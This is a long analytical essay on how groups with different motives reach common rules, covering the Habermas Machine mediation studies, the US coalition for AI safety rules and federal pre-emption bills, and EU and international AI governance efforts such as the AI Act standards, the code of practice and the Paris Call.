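Environmental groups and American chemical companies supported the ozone treaty for different reasons, and neither had to persuade the other to share its reasons. Environmental groups wanted to prevent skin cancer and crop damage. The companies expected tighter rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face the same limits.

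In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1995) argued that in much of law, people in a dispute "agree on the result and on relatively narrow or low-level explanations for it" without settling the principles behind it. When they cannot agree on an abstract principle, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein thought this was an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

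The US Endangered Species Act of 1973, which passed the House 355 to 4, is one example. Some people protect rare species because they believe humans have duties to other living things, others because an ecosystem may depend on those species, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. All of them can accept a law that forbids federal agencies from wiping out a listed species.

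The usual objection to agreeing on a rule for different reasons is that it only hides the dispute, which returns as soon as somebody has to apply the rule. This happened with the Endangered Species Act five years after it passed. Biologists had found the snail darter, a small fish with no known use, in a Tennessee river where a federal agency was building the Tellico Dam. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act forbade completing the dam, although it was nearly finished. People's reasons for supporting the act now mattered, because those who valued species for their possible usefulness could weigh the fish against the dam, while those who thought extinction wrong in itself could not. Congress set up a committee that could grant exemptions, and when the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress did so by statute in 1979.

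The objection is correct, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. The dispute returned over a single dam, in a country with a court and a legislature that could settle it, and the act survived. The cloning protocol has no comparable way to settle what a human being is, because each state decides for itself.

It is also only partly an agreement of Sunstein's kind, in which parties accept one result for several reasons. They have done so on cloned babies, but they have not agreed on a result for cloned embryos. Drafters can leave the reasons open and still have a rule, but if they leave open what the rule covers, they have put off part of the decision. The two omissions are easy to confuse because both produce a text that everyone can sign.

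### Can an AI write the text?

Negotiators usually find such wording by trial and error. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) tested whether a language model could find it faster, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can come to agree by reasoning together under ideal conditions.

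Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. The procedure for each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system ran a simulated ranked-choice election to pick the best.
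3. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals. They wrote shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

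Participants' views also shifted. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. The score did not change when other participants only read each other's opinions. The effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI, since views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

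In 60 percent of the rounds, participants reported no change in their view. Where groups disagreed at the start, the majority grew more often than the minority, even though the revised statements gave the minority's opinions slightly more weight than its size warranted.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, gave similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. People had already taken sides on it, as governments had on embryos by 2002.

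The study tested statements, not binding rules. Nobody who endorsed a paragraph on asylum had to live under it, pay for it or defend it to a party or a church. The statements dealt with at most two of the six things a common rule must settle, coverage and strictness. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept much of this. They do not intend the system to produce binding policies on its own, and they ask whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. Someone who knew how the system worked might exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement closer to their own view. They suggest that AI might one day help governments negotiate the text of a treaty, perhaps only in the first phase, with existing methods used for the high-stakes details.

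Critics question whether consensus should be the goal. The review *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered toward consensus. People may also not want AI's help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they already distrusted the technology.

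In an experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose among options, some with a language model as facilitator and some without. Groups with the model had four to five times the odds of reaching complete consensus in their votes, though the estimates are imprecise. Voting the same way in an experiment is also far from accepting a rule that others can enforce.

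### Does vague wording win people over?

Diplomats often assume that vague wording helps opponents agree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the idea partly on the Habermas Machine's statements. They measured a text's ambiguity by asking readers whether it permits particular cases. If *x* is the average verdict, with 1 for "permits" and 0 for "forbids", the ambiguity for that case is

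4*x*(1 − *x*),

which is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. If 10 percent of readers think a text permits something and the rest are sure it does not, the score is 0.36. At 30 percent it is 0.84. A text's overall score is the average across all the cases.

Vaguer statements did not attract wider support, contrary to what the researchers had expected. As statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Votes in four public consultations, one on ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, also showed no sign that vague proposals appealed more to both camps.

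These are correlations, and the readers were simulated by a language model, whose ambiguity scores matched those of real people only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.48) in the one field where the researchers compared them. The measure also averages over cases, so it may not distinguish a treaty that is vague only where its signatories disagreed from one that is vague throughout. The cloning protocol is of the first kind, and would score near 0 on a cloned baby and close to 1 on a cloned embryo in a laboratory. Governments also need only to accept a treaty, so a loss of enthusiasm may not matter to them. Still, the finding suggests that softer wording alone may not bring in the other side.

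### Remedies for the five obstacles

The table lists the five obstacles and the remedies for them, drawn from these cases and from the disputes over standards, phones and sacred values. "Evidence" means a remedy has worked in at least one real agreement or experiment, and "argument" means the case for it rests on reasoning or a model.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No available rule is better than none for everyone | Let willing states start and others stay out | Evidence: European cloning protocol, without Britain or Germany |
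| | Pay those who lose and limit trade with outsiders | Evidence: Montreal Protocol. Payment can backfire when an issue is sacred |
| Groups rank the rules differently | Percentage cuts from each party's own baseline | Evidence: Montreal Protocol |
| | Concessions by the winner, or a neutral tie-breaker | Mostly argument: bargaining models and a few cases |
| Groups dispute who decides | Leave a disputed word to national law | Evidence that it wins signatures, but it postpones the dispute |
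| | Allow a vote if consensus fails | Argument: Montreal's parties have rarely needed one |
| Groups doubt that others will comply | Start only when enough have joined, and choose limits that outsiders can check | Evidence: Montreal Protocol. Nobody has measured whether parents keep phone pledges |
| Signing costs a group standing with its members | Pair a partial rule with a wider one, as Article 18 did | Argument, consistent with the European protocol |
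| | State that the rule does not approve of what it omits | Argument only |
| | Agree on the result and leave the reasons open | Evidence: Endangered Species Act, though the dispute returned |
| | Use AI to draft wording that both sides can endorse | Evidence for statements, none for binding rules |

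## What divides the groups that want AI safety rules?

The American alliance that wants AI safety rules includes unions, evangelical leaders, parents' groups, AI researchers and political figures from both parties, who have signed a long list of shared principles. Like the people who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements, they do not have to live under what they endorsed. Many of them have also helped defeat attempts to stop the states from regulating AI, but they have not united behind a federal bill.

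### A meeting in New Orleans

In late January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressive organizers and commentators from the Trump movement. They did not know who else was coming until they walked in, according to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

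The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Its previous principles, written in 2017, had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money.

The coalition had drafted the text at earlier workshops and came to New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but could not attend. At least 94 percent of attendees approved each principle. The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4, and by early December 908 people and 313 organizations had signed it.

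The signers include the Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The organizations that signed include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The industry had no part in the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed.

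Signing committed the groups to little. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, signers "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone wrote the preamble. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, repeated that it supported "the spirit" and attached a statement asking for stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research. The federation did not sign. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed but said the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

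Staff of the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center attended the meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's website for it. None of the three organizations appeared on the list of signers that the institute published afterwards. They may be slow to endorse anything, but the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's extra statement suggests that concern about members' reactions played a part. A union that signed an AI text that left out bargaining rights would have to explain the omission to its members.

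### How popular are the principles?

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent preferred keeping humans in charge of AI with strong limits, and 10 percent preferred fast development with few rules. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89 percent chose human control with strong limits, as did 73 percent of Donald Trump's. A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe had 69 percent support and 9 percent opposition. Criminal penalties for some AI executives had 77 percent support.

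These numbers show that the public is uneasy about AI, but they are weak evidence of which law it would accept. The popular option in the main question combined human control with child protection, privacy, limits on corporate power and legal accountability, so a voter who cared about only one of these would still choose it. The poll also did not mention what any of the rules might cost. People rank human extinction below job losses and damage to relationships among their worries about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Researchers who fear extinction therefore need an alliance with unions more than the unions do.

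### From principles to law

The 33 principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and corporate accountability. Some are already close to rules. One would require clear labels on AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work, and another would deny AI systems legal personhood.

The declaration's principle on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The declaration does not define superintelligence or specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or whether the public shows its support through a poll, an election or a vote in Congress. Nobody has the job of stopping a company that goes ahead, and the ban would not reach a laboratory in a country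 that ignored it. Bannon and Bengio can both sign this principle, but they might disagree on these questions, which a statute would have to settle.

Other principles leave similar gaps:

| Principle | What a law would still have to settle |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems must not be able to improve themselves autonomously | Whether an AI that writes the training code for its successor is improving itself |
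| Prosperity from AI should be shared broadly | Whether through taxes, wages, public ownership or something else |
| Developers are liable for defects and inadequate safety controls | Whether the victim must prove carelessness, and how long after the harm a suit is possible |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and AI must not curtail free speech | Whether a limit on what a chatbot tells a child is a limit on speech |
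| Highly autonomous systems need independent oversight before development | Whether officials or private auditors provide it, and who pays |

The groups' disagreement about prosperity is over how to distribute the gains from AI. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a fund that would give the federal government half of each major AI company, arguing that the public's writing and art had made the technology possible. Many people who want the gains shared would strongly oppose his proposal.

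None of the 33 principles mentions the states or Congress, so the signers did not have to agree on which should regulate AI. Most of the fighting since then has been over that question.

### What the different groups want

Some groups, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prohibit or pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically everything. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one with current methods would probably kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute runs a separate call for a prohibition. Its signers include Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the institute's announcement of the declaration, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026).

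Others would let companies build powerful models if independent testers check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, wants the government to have a set procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the first checks itself because no market for independent private testing exists yet.

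A ban that lasts until scientists are satisfied is a license with a very demanding test, so supporters of a ban and supporters of licensing disagree mainly about how strict the test should be and who judges the results. They could still divide over licensing because it would allow companies to sell a model that passes, which somebody who thinks no present test can detect a deceptive superintelligence might see as approval. But PauseAI and ControlAI signed a declaration that calls for both a prohibition and independent oversight, so they do not seem to object to oversight itself.

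A third group is more concerned with what companies are doing now. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* accuses technology companies of using AI as an excuse to devalue workers, collect citizens' data and redirect the energy supply to their own needs. People who hold this view think a law limited to catastrophes would fail to address most of the damage.

Parents and unions have narrower aims. Weingarten's union had written "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools before it heard from the Future of Life Institute. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, signed the declaration. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants AI to serve the family and the American worker, and accuses Silicon Valley of trying to replace both.

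Finally, many people want states to keep the power to regulate AI. Carson argues that state lawmakers have been the backstop while Congress stalled. In 2025, 17 Republican governors also asked Congress to leave the states free to regulate AI. A governor who wants to protect children and a researcher who fears extinction can agree on this even if they don't agree on any AI rule.

### Defeating the moratorium

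In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. She then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

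Later that year Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but dropped it after state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions objected. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said "both sides are kind of dug in".

Most opponents of the moratorium rejected it because they saw it as worse than having no federal rule. States had laws on deepfakes, chatbots and the safety of advanced models, and Congress was proposing to suspend them and put almost nothing in their place. The votes against the moratorium are the alliance's clearest successes, but they are weak evidence that it can agree on a rule. Members only had to dislike the clause to delete it, and each kept the state laws they already preferred.

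### The Great American AI Act

A more serious offer came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines that as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

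In return, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still enforce laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office confirmed that the bill would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the bill could pre-empt all three.

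Carson complained that the bill would turn a floor "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration, praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought this did not justify pre-empting state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far to regulate the most advanced AI, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It would have welcomed a similar bill that displaced fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

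Some invented scores show why that advice is sensible:

| Outcome | Groups that rely on state laws | Members of Congress who want one national rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No federal law, and states carry on | 5 | 2 |
| Federal floor, with stricter state laws allowed | 9 | 1 |
| June draft | 4 | 7 |
| Narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers | 7 | 5 |

Groups that rely on state laws reject the June draft because it scores 4 for them, while the status quo scores 5. Members who want a single rule reject a federal floor because it would add another law to the state laws they already dislike. Neither bill improves on the status quo for everyone, which would be the obstacle if these were the only two options. The option in the table's last row is better than the status quo for both groups, so the remaining problem would be a distributional conflict over how much pre-emption to trade for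 how much federal power.

### Democrats against Democrats

The draft split House Democrats within a day. The party's House commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI opposed the draft's pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

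Trahan, who had told the House not to make families wait for a perfect child safety bill, made much the same argument about AI. Lieu agreed that the matter was urgent, but replied that in Congress "you have to build a consensus", which includes winning over outside groups. Their dispute seems to be partly about pre-emption of state laws and partly about keeping supporters' approval. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, and a Democrat who signed on would have had to explain that to the unions.

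Republicans did not unite behind the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, largely agreed with its supporters on what the rule should do, including pre-emption, but preferred that the Energy and Commerce Committee write the AI bill.

In July Obernolte introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, which comes closer to LawAI's advice. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the bill would bar states only from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The federal government could issue emergency orders restricting a model. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of the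 June draft's 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill.

### Who should run the tests?

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a stricter Senate bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program for the most advanced models at the Department of Energy. A company that refused to take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill responds to the fear that companies will not follow safety rules if they assess themselves. It also raises the question of who should control testing, because the government's existing AI testing center is part of the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees.

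By September 2026 Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating another Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

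The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. People who distrust the companies will not accept the companies' own results, and people who distrust the government will not want officials to delay a product. Both sides could accept the same safety threshold and still reject the bill over testing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections in the nuclear test talks.

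On September 9, Cantwell posted her concerns about the talks on X. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) describes the wider disagreement as one over how far the legislation should go, which is a conflict over strictness. Pre-emption probably mattered to Cantwell too, given her 2025 amendment and her objections to the House's child safety bill. President Trump was another obstacle, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that he remained opposed to regulation.

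### After the midterms

In November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) expects states to keep passing different AI laws, but says the new Congress could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Lieu's commission had promised a framework for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of the year. Every bill from the old Congress lapses in January, including the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

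The election may have made a compromise harder in the short run. In the invented scores, groups that rely on state laws would get 7 from a compromise now. If they refuse, they keep the state laws, worth 5, and have some chance of getting a federal floor worth 9 from the new Congress. Refusing is better if they think the chance of that floor is above 50 percent, since 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7. A group that put the chance at 25 percent in September should have compromised then, but if it now puts the chance at 75 percent, it should hold out.

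That second figure would be optimistic. Senate Democrats will still need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Republicans who want pre-emption can also wait, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. If those suits succeed, having no federal law will become worse for the groups that depend on the states.

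### An agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), which predates these bills, suggested how people worried about different AI risks could work together. It described a loose division between scholars concerned with present problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and scholars concerned with much more capable future systems. The two groups differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate. They also disagree about evidence, for instance whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of what might go wrong later, and about whether policy made now will still matter when the technology has changed.

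Stix and Maas thought people often exaggerate these differences. Surveillance and job losses will grow as AI improves, and a society already in turmoil will handle advanced AI badly. They proposed that the two groups reach what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they back particular policies together but keep their separate reasons. They thought this was appropriate when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

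Stix and Maas's argument depends on the premise that a united community has more influence. As evidence, they compared three earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to shape policy. Biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Scientists who opposed missile defenses held to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. These cases are suggestive at best, because Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate the point and did not look for united communities that failed.

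The votes on state laws fit the proposal well. Groups worried about extinction, jobs, children and civil liberties opposed pre-emption together, each for its own reasons. They probably had more influence together than apart. The governors' opposition and Blackburn's change of mind also mattered, though, and nobody can separate the effects.

The declaration fits less well. Its signers accept general principles but have not settled what most of those principles would require, so it resembles the Rome Call more than the Endangered Species Act. It does show that the division has softened. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress attended the New Orleans meeting, and his biography on the meeting's website calls the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" counterproductive for both sides.

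Stix and Maas also wrote about scholars, who can cooperate on a project without asking anyone's permission. Unions and churches, however, answer to their members, and politicians answer to voters. The main dispute in Congress, over federal and state power, does not divide groups by whether they focus on present or future risks. Carson's group, which concentrates on advanced AI, was on the same side as the ACLU.

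The June draft could have divided the alliance between people worried about the future and people worried about the present. It offered new federal rules on catastrophic risk, which the first group wants most, in exchange for displacing state laws on training data and labeling, which matter more to the second. Steinhauser's and Carson's groups refused the trade, but it would also have displaced state safety laws they valued. Their refusal therefore does not show that they would give up something they want in order to protect their allies' laws.

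The FRONTIER Act is a better test because it would leave state laws on training data and labeling in place. Safety groups would have to decide whether federal emergency powers are worth giving up new state laws on catastrophic risk. The ACLU and the AFL-CIO would lose little directly but also gain little, and could reasonably ask what the safety groups would do for workers and civil liberties in return.

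## What would a coalition on AI safety standards have to settle first?

The US Congress has not passed a binding AI law, but the European Union passed one, the AI Act, in 2024. The EU left much of the technical detail to a standards committee, which then missed two deadlines. Companies have signed a voluntary European code, governments have signed a declaration in Paris, and the United States and China have held talks that each side describes differently. All of these efforts face the same disputes over which models a rule should cover, how much risk is too much, who tests, what happens when a model fails a test, and whether rivals will comply.

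### A law that had to wait for its standards

The AI Act places duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that judges whether a person is creditworthy. It states these duties broadly, and technical standards explain how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators assume it has obeyed the corresponding part of the law.

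The Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC, two linked organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts so that the standards could be ready by the end of 2026. By October 2026 only one standard had taken effect, covering quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its AI.

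Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reproduces an explanation that the delay is due to the complexity of the subject, legal requirements that no existing international standard covers, and the need for JTC 21 to build consensus among an unusually large and varied membership. Nobody has studied JTC 21 as Simcoe studied the IETF, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from companies fighting over whose practices become the standard. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint from critics who had pressed the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and its mix of experts.

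The committee's delay led to a change in the law. Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them only once the standards were ready, or by December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, according to the trade body Leaseurope. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead: December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, cites the late standards as one reason for it. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties were due to begin.

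Fixed dates were the better choice. In an ordinary standards contest, delay hurts every member. Here, members that disliked the duties gained 16 months from the delay, whoever caused it, and tying the start date to the committee's work would have given them another reason to be slow. This doesn't mean that anyone stalled on purpose. A neutral party could also have stepped in, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer temporary alternatives if the standards left gaps, but lawmakers moved the deadline instead. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, argued that Brussels had only gained time.

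In the same regulation, European lawmakers quickly agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers tools intended for this purpose and general tools that foreseeably produce such material because their makers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators will have to decide what is reasonable, as American courts would under the Senate's duty of care for social media. Lawmakers accepted this vague wording because nobody was willing to defend the images.

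### Who signed the code for the largest models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for these models. The Commission points companies to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

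Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not create a legal presumption that it complies. About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer signed. Google signed but warned that European rules could slow the technology down. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta declined to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the law required.

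Dividing the code into chapters probably won xAI's signature on safety, since a single text would have included the copyright terms it rejected. That left authors and publishers without a copyright promise from xAI. But the duties in the act still bind companies that refuse the code, including Meta, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The London think tank Chatham House calls the code "a highly contested and non-binding instrument", which is true but leaves out the law behind it.

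The safety chapter leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies that sign it. Each company has to justify its answer. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it has already shown a similar model to be safe or can't find anyone qualified.

### What the Paris Call leaves out

On November 9, 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, many by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signing states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's version from the next morning, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra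 Leone but drops one company, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

The published texts also differ by one word. Canada's version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Canada noted that the statement was still being updated, so the difference may be a late edit rather than a disagreement, but verification is the item arms control negotiators found hardest.

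The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

The declaration's wording supports the complaint. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, which a company could reasonably read as permission to carry on as before. A stronger paragraph commits the signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, along with independent evaluation. That could matter in a country with a strict standard, but it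 adds little in a country with none. The declaration sets no dates and no shared limit on risk.

Governments also seem to be competing over whose text others will sign. On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, but France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France had its own declaration. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take AI norms to the G20 in 2027. At the end of November, the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) asked nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

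### Two accounts of the same talks

Chinese leaders endorse that principle too. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

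Two sides can publish matching accounts of what they agreed when both want to. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this publicly.

The earlier talks of 2026 were mainly about setting up ways to communicate. In May, Bessent said Washington and Beijing would create a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

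Chatham House gives two reasons to expect little more. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting international limits. Chatham House also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This objection is an obstacle only to some kinds of testing, because an evaluator can learn a lot by questioning a model without holding a copy. But without some access to the weights, the evaluator cannot be sure that the model it questioned is the one the company later uses.

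The table compares the European code and the Paris Call with an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, which GCSP describes.

| Question | EU code of practice | Paris Call | US order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models? | Safety chapter: presumed to cover any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Frontier models", undefined | "Covered frontier models", with a focus on cybersecurity |
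| How much risk is too much? | Each company decides and justifies its answer | No shared limit | No shared limit |
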